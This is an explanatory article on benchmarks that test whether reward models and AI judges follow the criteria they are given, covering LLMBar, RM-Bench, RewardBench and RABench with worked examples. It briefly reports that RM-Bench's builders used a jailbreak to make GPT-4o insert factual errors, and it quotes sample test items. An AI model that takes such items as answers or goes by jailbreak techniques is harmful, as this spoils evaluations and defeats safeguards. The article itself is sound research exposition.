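# Benchmarks for Whether Reward Models and AI Judges Follow the Criteria They Are Given

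## What it means for a judge to follow a stated criterion

A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually so that developers can train the language model towards higher scores. An AI judge is a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that someone has prompted to score an answer or compare two, without special training for the task. Both stand in for human raters, who are slower and more expensive. Many of these systems now also receive a written criterion, which may be a principle such as "prefer concise answers", a rubric (a list of criteria, often written for one prompt) or a statement of what a particular user likes. Researchers have built test sets to find out whether the verdicts follow that criterion or a general sense of what a good answer looks like.

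### What the judges read and where their verdicts go

A discriminative reward model, also called a scalar reward model, outputs one number per answer and no written reasoning. A generative reward model writes an assessment and then gives a score, a choice or a ranking. Discriminative models typically take in the prompt and the answer with no instructions for judging, according to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal answers. Generative reward models and AI judges work from a text prompt that can include a criterion.

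The division is not absolute. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, trained a scalar model that reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer fulfils the principle. Its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The model takes less than a tenth of a second per task, while the generative reward models in the same comparison take more than ten seconds.

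*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three points at which a language model can learn or benefit from such scores. During training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When answering a user, the system can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection). After generating an answer, the system can also revise it using the score or a written critique.

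Some developers now use an AI judge with a rubric instead of a reward model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and found that changing only the judge made the results vary substantially. What the trained model learns therefore depends on both the written rubric and how the judge interprets it.

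Judges also grade finished models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave this practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported early on that judges tended to favour answers because of their position in the prompt, and to favour longer answers even when shorter ones were clearer or more accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls the test circular when a developer uses the same family of judges for both the training reward and the final grade, because the model has already learned to produce whatever such a judge scores highly.

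### What a model learns from bare preferences

The usual training data for a discriminative reward model are comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

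If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

The formula has no term for why an annotator chose A. Suppose that 70% of the annotators want detail and always choose a long answer, while 30% want brevity and always choose a short one. The best fit scores the long answer about 0.85 higher than the short one. The fit would be the same if all the annotators shared one standard and each chose the long answer 70% of the time. Further training can then magnify the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised solution in which RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours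 high scores. At β = 5, a lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by roughly 70.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences annotators but is not given to the model. In their example, Anthropic's public dataset, annotators compared answers for helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. Merging the two parts hides from the model which standard produced each label. *Distributional Preference Learning* also proves that, with unlimited data and full freedom to fit the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting-theory rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives.

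Suppose 55% of the labels come from people who want brevity and rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 45% come from people who want a full but orderly explanation and rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one last. The short answer beats each rival 55% of the time, so its average win rate is 55%. The medium answer beats the short one 45% of the time and the long one every time, so its average is 72.5%. The model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although most of the labels come from people who prefer the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favour compromise answers over polarising ones.

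Developers often cannot find out which criteria shaped a reward model's training labels, because many public preference datasets do not document the criteria their annotators used, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*. The criteria can also differ between sources. Wang and colleagues observe that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on StackExchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. Applications differ in what they need too. In Yu and colleagues' example, a customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail. If a reward model combines criteria in the wrong way for an application, the developer has to collect new comparisons and train it again. A stated criterion should make that unnecessary, provided that the judge uses it.

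### Following as dependence on the criterion

Yu and colleagues define the task formally. Given a criterion P, a prompt Q and answers X1 to Xk, the judge returns a score S(P, Q, Xi) for each answer, which should reflect how well the answer meets P. A judge that only compares answers ranks them instead of scoring them, but it also takes P as an input.

A judge follows a criterion if its verdict depends on the criterion in the way the criterion requires. If someone replaces the criterion with one that favors a different answer, the verdict should change accordingly. A judge fails if it ranks the answers the same way whatever the criterion is, or if it misreads the criterion, so that its verdict changes in the wrong way. Including the criterion in the input does not guarantee that the judge follows it. A scalar model that never learned to use a principle will still return a number when one is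 pasted in front of the prompt.

Following a stated criterion is different from agreeing with human preference. Older test sets mostly compare a judge's generic preference, which is the ranking it gives without a criterion, with the votes of human raters. Those votes are an unreliable target because raters often disagree. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite agreement between human annotators of 66% and 63% on two widely used sets, where chance agreement would be 50%. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, attribute such low agreement to questions that leave out context the answer depends on. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

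Pitis and colleagues also show that a model's error on an underspecified question is at most the error it would make if it knew the true context plus the change in its verdict from guessing the context wrong. A test that states the criterion removes the guessing, so it measures the first kind of error.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the prompt "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" The short answer, "About 8 minutes and 20 seconds", is correct. The long answer gives the distance to the Sun and the speed of light, explains the division, adds that the distance varies over the year, and concludes with "about 9 minutes", which is slightly wrong. A judge that follows the stated criterion should choose the short answer under "prefer accuracy" and the long one under "prefer detail".

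Suppose a judge compares the same two answers twice, first by which is correct and then by which is longer, and the correct answer is the shorter one. A judge that always picks the correct answer gets only the first verdict right, and a judge that always picks the longer answer gets only the second right. Both ignore the stated criterion, and both are right half the time. A judge has to use the stated criterion to get both verdicts right.

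The always-correct judge is the better of the two for most purposes. Anyone who writes "prefer detail" may well take accuracy for granted, but then the criterion they intend is "prefer detail among accurate answers", and the written criterion omits the accuracy condition. Benchmark authors face this ambiguity each time they decide which verdict counts as correct (the gold label), and short principles are more prone to it than long ones.

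### How a judge can score well without reading the criterion

The two criteria conflict in the sunlight pair. In most pairs of real answers they do not, because a capable model tends to write answers that are more accurate, clearer and more complete all at once. If a test set consists largely of pairs without such a conflict, a judge that can tell which answer is better overall will do well on it without knowing P.

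A judge that ignores the stated criterion can still score well if the generally better answer usually meets it. Let a be the share of pairs in which the generally better answer is also the one that meets the criterion, and let q be how often the judge picks the generally better answer. If q is the same whether or not that answer meets the criterion, the judge's expected accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). With a = 0.85 and q = 0.9, this is 78%, and a judge that always picked the generally better answer would reach 85%. At a = 0.5, expected accuracy is 50% for every value of q.

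A raw score therefore means little without a criterion-blind baseline, which is the score on the same test of a model that is not given the criterion. This baseline can be very high. On their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured 89.5% for a model that was not given the principle, compared with 91.6% for their scalar model that was. Using a separate reward model as the baseline shows how much of the test a model can pass on generic preference alone. Running the same judge with and without the criterion shows how much the criterion contributes to that judge's score, so it is the better comparison for measuring following.

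### Four measures

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that the gold label marks as better. Because the order of the answers affects judges' choices, testers usually run each pair twice, swapping the order. *LegalRewardBench* averages the two results, whereas Wang and colleagues count a pair as correct only if a judge that compares answers is right in both orders. They report results for one generative model, RewardAnything-8B, on JudgeBench, a test set that deals mainly with correctness: 77.1% with the better answer first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% under the strict rule. The average would have been 71.1%. Guessing gives 50% under averaging but only 25% under the strict rule, so scores from the two methods can't be compared.

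**Positional agreement** is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer after the two answers swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this "position consistency". A judge that always chooses the first answer has a positional agreement of zero, but its accuracy averaged over both orders is 50%. Zeng and colleagues found that the open model Falcon-180B-Chat had a positional agreement of only 12% under one prompt. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is good, because it can choose the wrong answer in both orders. A model that scores each answer separately has perfect agreement by construction, since the order of the answers can't affect its scores.

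**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two rankings of the same list agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the gold ranking is A, B, C, D and the judge's is B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Rankings matter because common training methods reward an answer according to how it compares with a group of others. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) makes this point in criticizing tests that use only pairs.

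Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Yu and colleagues' results for scalar models fit this formula: an accuracy of 63.0% corresponds to a tau of 0.26, and 71.4% to 0.43. Their results for the general model Qwen3-8B, 71.3% and 0.53, do not fit, which suggests that they handled ties or failed outputs differently when computing the two measures.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e). Suppose two annotators check 100 gold labels, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. If each had accepted 50, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

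### What the benchmarks hold fixed and what they vary

Tests with misleading pairs, such as LLMBar (Zeng et al.), use the same criterion throughout and vary the answers' surface features, so that the worse answer often has the better tone or layout. Ranking tests, such as RABench (Yu et al.), use one prompt and one principle per item and vary how closely the answers follow that principle. PrincipleBench (Wang et al.) includes only two answers per item, one that satisfies the principle and one that doesn't.

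Flip tests keep the prompt and both answers fixed and change only the criterion. Pitis and colleagues used pairs of answers whose correct order reverses when the criterion changes, so a judge that ignores the criterion scores only 50%. In rubric checks, the answer is fixed and the judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) applies this method to research and coding done by AI agents. Tests with described users vary the person whose values and tastes the judge has to apply. To test taste, *EVALUESTEER* (2025) rewrites an answer to be longer or shorter, or more or less confident, while keeping its ideas the same.

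## Pairs in which the worse answer looks better: LLMBar and RM-Bench

In October 2023, Zeng and colleagues released LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers for testing AI judges. In each pair, one answer follows an instruction, such as a question or a writing task, and the other does not. Following the instruction is the only criterion. In 319 of the pairs, the adversarial set, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction tends to look better because it is longer, more polished or better laid out. The other 100 pairs, the natural set, represent more ordinary material.

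### Building the pairs

The natural pairs come from two existing collections, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², whose labels often reflected only an annotator's taste. One AlpacaFarm instruction was to write a question with a yes-or-no answer, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labelled better than "Did you attend the meeting?" Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs like this one and repaired others. An instruction to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" could mean negating it or reordering it, so they rewrote the instruction to specify a syntactic inversion and changed one answer to "Covered with snow were the trees."

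For the adversarial pairs, they took instructions from three public training datasets (Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT) and produced misleading wrong answers in four ways.

The Neighbor subset (134 pairs) uses good answers to the wrong question. For an instruction I from a dataset D, a program looks for another instruction in D that resembles I without meaning the same thing. An embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, and sim(I, I″) is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is higher the closer the instructions are in meaning. The rule is

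I′ = the I″ in D with the highest sim(I, I″), subject to sim(I, I″) < ε.

The threshold ε excludes near-paraphrases, because a good answer to a paraphrase of I would also be a good answer to I. The correct answer to I comes from a weak model, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. The wrong answer is the dataset's answer to I′, which is likely to be better written because it came from a stronger source: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in Alpaca, human writers in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT.

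For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. These pairs are less varied than the retrieved ones because GPT-4 usually just swapped a phrase. For example, it changed a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry".

For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 received the original instruction and a request for an answer that seems right but does not help. Most of its attempts failed because they were either correct or obviously bad.

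The researchers wrote the Manual subset (46 pairs) themselves. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is "There was an independence referendum." The wrong answer is a paragraph about the region's location, language, economy and independence movement, with no mention of the referendum.

A pair from the Neighbor subset shows the whole procedure. The instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. Each face has an area of 16 and there are six faces, so the correct answer is "96", and that is all the better answer contains. The retrieved neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. Its answer explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s². A judge that checks the answers against the instruction should choose "96", because the other answer never gives the area of this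 cube. A judge that likes explanations will choose the formula. (The explanation is also muddled: it says to multiply a side by itself twice, which does not give 6s².)

### The filter and its effect on ChatGPT

Zeng and colleagues kept only candidate pairs that misled an existing judge. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair, with the answers in both orders, for a total of eight verdicts. If most of the eight favoured the correct answer, they dropped the pair. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand.

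This filter lowers ChatGPT's score regardless of its real ability. Suppose a judge is right on 700 of 1,000 candidate pairs and wrong on the other 300 in both orders. A filter based on that judge alone keeps only the 300, so the judge scores 0% on the finished test. With four judges and eight verdicts the effect is milder, but the four judges together were right at most half the time on the pairs that were kept. ChatGPT's score on the adversarial set therefore can't be compared directly with the scores of models that weren't used in the filter. Those models also lose points, to the extent that the same pairs mislead them.

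The hand corrections loosen this bound a little. In the cube pair, LLaMA-7B originally answered 144, and the researchers changed this to 96 after running the filter. The ChatGPT judges had therefore compared a wrong number with a correct formula, so choosing the formula was reasonable.

### Scores with a plain prompt

The plain prompt tells the judge to select the better answer for the given instruction and give no explanation. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of the answers. The last three rows are models trained on preference data. SteamSHP takes both answers as input and picks one, while the two AlpacaFarm models score each answer separately.

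| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
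| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, AI labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

GPT-4 scores 20 points lower on the adversarial set than on the natural set, and most of the others drop far more. The last column weights the four subsets equally, although Neighbor is nearly three times the size of GPTOut. If every pair counts equally, GPT-4's score on the adversarial set falls from 73.1% to about 71%.

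The weaker judges do much worse on Neighbor and GPTInst than on GPTOut. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for example, scores 55.3% on GPTOut and 19.0% on Neighbor. The likely reason is that a wrong answer in Neighbor or GPTInst is a good answer to a different instruction, so a judge has to compare it with the given instruction to see that it is wrong. In GPTOut, the wrong answer is poor in its own right, and a judge that assesses only general quality has some chance of rejecting it. Neighbor and GPTInst are therefore better tests of whether a judge's verdict depends on the instruction.

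GPT-4's errors do not seem to come from the comparison format. When Zeng and colleagues had it rate each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 9, it scored 74.0% on the adversarial set. ChatGPT gave both answers the same rating in more than 40% of pairs.

The plain prompt's criterion is also vague, since "better for the given instruction" could cover tone and detail. Adding written rules that prioritize following the instruction raised GPT-4's score to 80.8% but left ChatGPT's at 30.6%, so vagueness explains some of GPT-4's errors but none of ChatGPT's.

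### Scores below chance

A judge can score 50% by guessing or by always choosing the first answer. Falcon-180B-Chat comes close to this, since it chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown on only about 40% of adversarial pairs.

Random guessing is unlikely to produce a score well below 50%. Going by its subset scores, the AlpacaFarm model with AI labels judged 83 of 319 pairs correctly, whereas coin flips would get about 160 right, with a standard deviation of about 9. The model must be detecting some difference between the two answers and rewarding the worse answer for it. Reversing its verdicts would get 74% of the pairs right. If used as a training signal on prompts like these, a model at chance would add noise, while this one would push the trained model towards answers that ignore the instruction.

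Scores on the natural set help show what such a model rewards. Suppose a judge never checks the instruction and picks the better-looking answer 70% of the time. If the better-looking answer is always correct in the natural set and never correct in the adversarial set, the judge scores 70% on the first and 30% on the second, for a total of 100%. The AlpacaFarm model with AI labels scores 68.0% and 31.1%, for a total of 99%. The totals are 95% for SteamSHP, 108% for the other AlpacaFarm model, 110% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and 167% for GPT-4. Real pairs don't follow the assumption about looks this strictly, so the totals are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with the idea that most of these judges were scoring appearance and GPT-4 mostly was not.

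A score of 31% shows that a reward model gives more weight to appearance than to the instruction when the two conflict, not that it prefers the wrong answer on most prompts. Zeng and colleagues filtered for pairs that were likely to mislead.

### RM-Bench: the same error in plain and elaborate dress

LLMBar's wrong answers can differ from the right ones in length, tone, layout and subject at once, so we can't tell from a low score which of these misled the judge. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies content and style separately. It has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in general chat. The criterion is correctness, except for safety prompts, where it is refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

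For most prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, so a reward model cannot find the correct one by recognising the work of a stronger model. In mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem, checked them against known solutions or unit tests, and kept one that passed and one that failed. In chat, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators verified both versions. For 284 harmful requests, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers instead.

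GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that it existed in three styles: a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Three correct versions and three wrong versions make nine possible pairs for each prompt:

- In three "easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In three "normal" pairs, the styles match.
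- In three "hard" pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The same underlying answers appear in all three groups, so differences between a model's scores come from how the styles are paired. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on easy, normal and hard pairs. One that rated answers only on style and always favoured the more elaborate one would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

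Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by 0.01. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, above that of the correct answer. The short false answer still scored slightly below the correct one, so the model's weak response to the error produced a wrong ranking only when the answers also differed in style.

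The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. These four from their top 20 show the range of patterns, in percent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest average score but scored below chance on the hard pairs, as did 12 others in the top 20. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Reward models had difficulty telling right from wrong answers in both domains even when the styles matched. When a judge can barely distinguish two answers by content, a slight bias toward style is enough to make it choose the wrong one.

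SOLAR has the best hard score in the top 20, but it scores 12 points lower on easy pairs than on hard ones. This suggests a preference for plain answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. The hard score alone would make SOLAR look resistant to style. The gap between easy and hard scores is a better measure, and Skywork scores 42 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones.

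Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep one from influencing the other. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

One objection to the design is that the short versions are summaries, so they differ from the long ones in content as well as style. In the chat domain, correct answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) in the short style and 423 in the formatted one. A reward model that prefers a long answer with one error to a short answer with none may be rewarding the true statements in the long one, but the gold labels count that preference as a mistake. Comparing detailed plain text with detailed Markdown avoids this problem, since GPT-4o had to remove the formatting without changing the content.

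### LLMBar inside RewardBench

LLMBar reached a much wider audience through RewardBench, a public leaderboard that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. All 419 LLMBar pairs are in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" section, where they make up 92% of the 456 items. The other 37 come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

From the start, leading reward models got nearly every pair right in the ordinary Chat section but far fewer in Chat Hard. One of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best of the more than 80 models in the paper, scored 76.8% on Chat Hard. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs alone, it was right about 70% of the time, close to GPT-4 with a plain prompt.

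Well-regarded reward models still had the problem that Zeng and colleagues found in 2023. Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored 80.0% on the natural pairs, but only 31.3% on Neighbor and 23.9% on GPTInst. The larger Starling-RM-34B scored 91.0% on the natural pairs and 76.6% on GPTOut, but the same 31.3% on Neighbor. It was better at judging the quality of answers, but no better at detecting when an answer responded to a different question.

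Some chat models showed the reverse pattern. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored only 57.3% on the ordinary Chat section but 83.6% on Neighbor. Lambert and colleagues used such models as judges through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more probability the trained model assigns it, given the prompt, than a reference model does. That may explain the result, since an answer to a different question is improbable given this prompt, even if it is well written.

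### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen judges on LLMBar's adversarial set, from small open-weight models to GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro. It also measured how often each judge's verdict on other questions changed when the answers swapped places. Judges that changed their verdicts more often also made more errors on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The judges' LLMBar scores must therefore have differed, but the group includes models of very different ability, so the correlation could come mainly from the gap between weak and strong judges. The paper describes the differences in quality within LLMBar's pairs as coarse.

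*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for open-weight models on Chat Hard, excluding 100 items that the researchers set aside to develop their own method. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 64.6%, rising to 81.2% when it could reason at length before answering. Two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 80.1% and 83.2%. The best result was 87.6%, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a written guide to judging produced by the researchers' method.

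Chat Hard scores make LLMBar look easier than it is, because about 30% of the items are natural pairs or MT-Bench pairs. If a model gets 95% of those right, an overall score of 83% implies about 78% on the adversarial pairs, and an overall score of 65% implies a little over 50% on them. By this estimate, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning is near chance on the adversarial pairs, and the strongest of these models with a plain prompt is a few points above the 2023 version of GPT-4.

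LLMBar therefore still separates weak judges from strong ones, and it distinguishes a model that reasons first from the same model answering immediately. It does little to rank the strong judges, because the three scores between 80% and 83% are each based on 356 items and have a standard error of about 2 points. Those scores are still below the ceiling, since Zeng and colleagues' expert annotators agreed on 95% of a sample of adversarial pairs. The strongest closed models of 2026 may be closer to the ceiling, but Yue and colleagues did not test any.

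The same models' scores differ more on RewardBench 2, a 2025 successor with four answers per item in most sections. In its section on precise instruction following, where random guessing would score 25%, Yue and colleagues measured 45.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 46.7% for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning and 63.3% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

*VERA* (2026) presents a method for estimating from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The paper also measured how well a trained Qwen3-8B judge's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless. The value was 0.80 on RewardBench 2 and 0.58 on LLMBar, and it was 0.47 on LLMBar when the judge stated its confidence in words. A developer who sends only the judge's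 low-confidence verdicts to a human would therefore miss many of the errors on pairs like these. The estimate from internal activations did no better on LLMBar (0.57) when the researchers built it on another dataset. It reached 0.75 when they built it on labelled LLMBar verdicts, though they also chose its settings on those same pairs.

Yue and colleagues report RM-Bench scores averaged over all nine style pairings. Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning or special training as a judge, scored 71.9%, slightly above the 70.1% of the best reward model in 2024, though on a somewhat smaller set of items. Its weakest domain was code, at 60.0%. These averages do not show whether models have become less swayed by style, because a model can raise its average by improving only on the normal pairs.

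### A criterion that never changes

Every LLMBar pair has a different instruction, but the criterion is always to prefer the answer that follows the instruction. A judge with a fixed preference for such answers would pass even if it ignored its own prompt's directions on how to judge. For example, ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, is never given the criterion but still gets about 70% of the adversarial pairs right. A high score on LLMBar therefore shows that a judge's generic preference fits this one criterion, but it isn't evidence that the judge would apply a different criterion if asked.

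RM-Bench has the same limit, except that it tests for correctness instead of instruction following. A reward model trained to ignore length and formatting completely could get every pair right, but it would have no way to favour detailed answers with headings if a user asked for them.

Zeng and colleagues came closer to changing the criterion in some small additional sets. The instructions in one set, Negation, deliberately ask for an unhelpful answer. With a prompt that included general rules for judging, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 99.2% on a companion set called Normal and 5.9% on Negation, because it picked the helpful answer almost every time, even when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. GPT-4 scored 100% on Normal and 97.5% on Negation.

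GPT-4 did badly on another of these sets, Constraint, in which the instruction requires a particular feature of wording and puts it ahead of factuality, coherence and helpfulness. It scored 46.6%, even though its verdict stayed the same on 76% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Some of the errors may be failures to see which answer met the requirement, since checking can involve counting, which language models of the time did poorly. But a judge that was merely unsure would have changed its verdict more often, so GPT-4 was fairly consistently applying some standard other than the one in the instruction.

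## Ranking answers under a stated principle: RABench

LLMBar and RM-Bench each test a single fixed criterion. RABench, which Yu and colleagues introduced in June 2025, includes a principle with every item. The judge is given the principle, a prompt and a list of answers, and ranks the answers by how well they follow the principle. The set has 1,002 of these rankings and 50 principles, or about 20 rankings per principle on average.

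### Principles, prompts and answers

Yu and colleagues put together 200 principles by hand in five categories: structure (53), style (47), tone (36), logic (35) and content (29). They sampled 50 for RABench and used the other 150 to train their reward model, RewardAnything. The test principles are therefore new to that model, although they come from the same people and the same five categories as its training principles.

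Many of the principles describe qualities that most readers want anyway. The paper's example for structure specifies "a clear, well-organized information flow", and its example for logic specifies "coherent thought processes". A judge with sensible general taste will often rank answers correctly under such principles without reading the principles. Another principle in the paper specifies "gentle teasing about the user's queries", which a judge relying on general taste is much less likely to reward.

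The prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and come from *RewardBench*, the leaderboard that also includes LLMBar. Yu and colleagues discarded RewardBench's answers and labels, which reflected its own standard of helpfulness and harmlessness. Ten language models then wrote new answers, each instructed to try to follow the principle.

These models differed greatly in ability. They included GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship at the time, as well as Gemma3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are small enough to run on a phone. Since every answer was meant to follow the principle, the answers differ mainly in how well they do so. A very small model that can't keep to a tone is also likely to get the code wrong, so the answer that follows the principle better will often be better overall.

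Yu and colleagues say that the 1,002 rankings are equivalent to 31,806 pairs, or 31.7 pairs per ranking. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight answers, 36 for nine and 45 for ten. The average ranking must therefore have eight or nine answers, although ten models wrote them. The paper doesn't explain why the number is below ten. RewardAnything's training set, which the team built in much the same way, has about 43 pairs per ranking, close to the 45 expected for ten answers.

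### Merging four rankings into one

Four AI judges supplied the labels: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the principle and ranked the answers from best to worst. Yu and colleagues then used a consensus algorithm to merge the four sets of verdicts.

For each judge's ranking, the algorithm finds the longest sequence of answers whose order has enough support. The sequence has to keep that judge's order, but it can skip answers. The level of support required is a setting, and the paper's example is three out of four judges. The algorithm then keeps the longest sequence it found across all the judges' rankings.

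Suppose the judges give four answers these scores, and each judge ranks the answers in the order of its scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Judge 1's ranking is A, B, C, D. All four judges score A above B, so B can follow A in a run. Only judges 1 and 2 score B above C, so C can't follow B. All four score both B and C above D. That leaves two runs of three answers: A, B, D and A, C, D. The paper's pseudocode keeps the first one it finds, which is A, B, D. None of the other judges' rankings produces a longer run, so A, B, D becomes the core of the gold ranking.

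The pseudocode then appends any leftover answers at the bottom, in the source judge's order. C is left over, so the gold ranking is A, B, D, C. The judges disagreed only about B and C, but that disagreement led the algorithm to wrongly rank C below D, even though all four judges scored C above D. A judge that ranked the answers A, B, C, D would get five of the six pairs right, and one that ranked them A, C, B, D would get four, so none of the four judges that produced this label would score 100% on it.

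The gold scores can also contradict the gold ranking, because the algorithm copies them unchanged from the source judge. In this example, C has a gold score of 3 and D has a 1, but D ranks higher. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they computed accuracy from the scores or from the ranking.

The pseudocode counts a judge as supporting "B before C" if its score for B is at least as high as its score for C, so a tie supports both orders. If judge 3 had given B and C the same score, B before C would have had three supporters and the gold ranking would have been A, B, C, D. But if two judges tie B and C, one prefers B and one prefers C, both orders have three supporters, and the result can depend on which judge's ranking the program reads first. Ties must be common, since up to ten answers share five possible scores.

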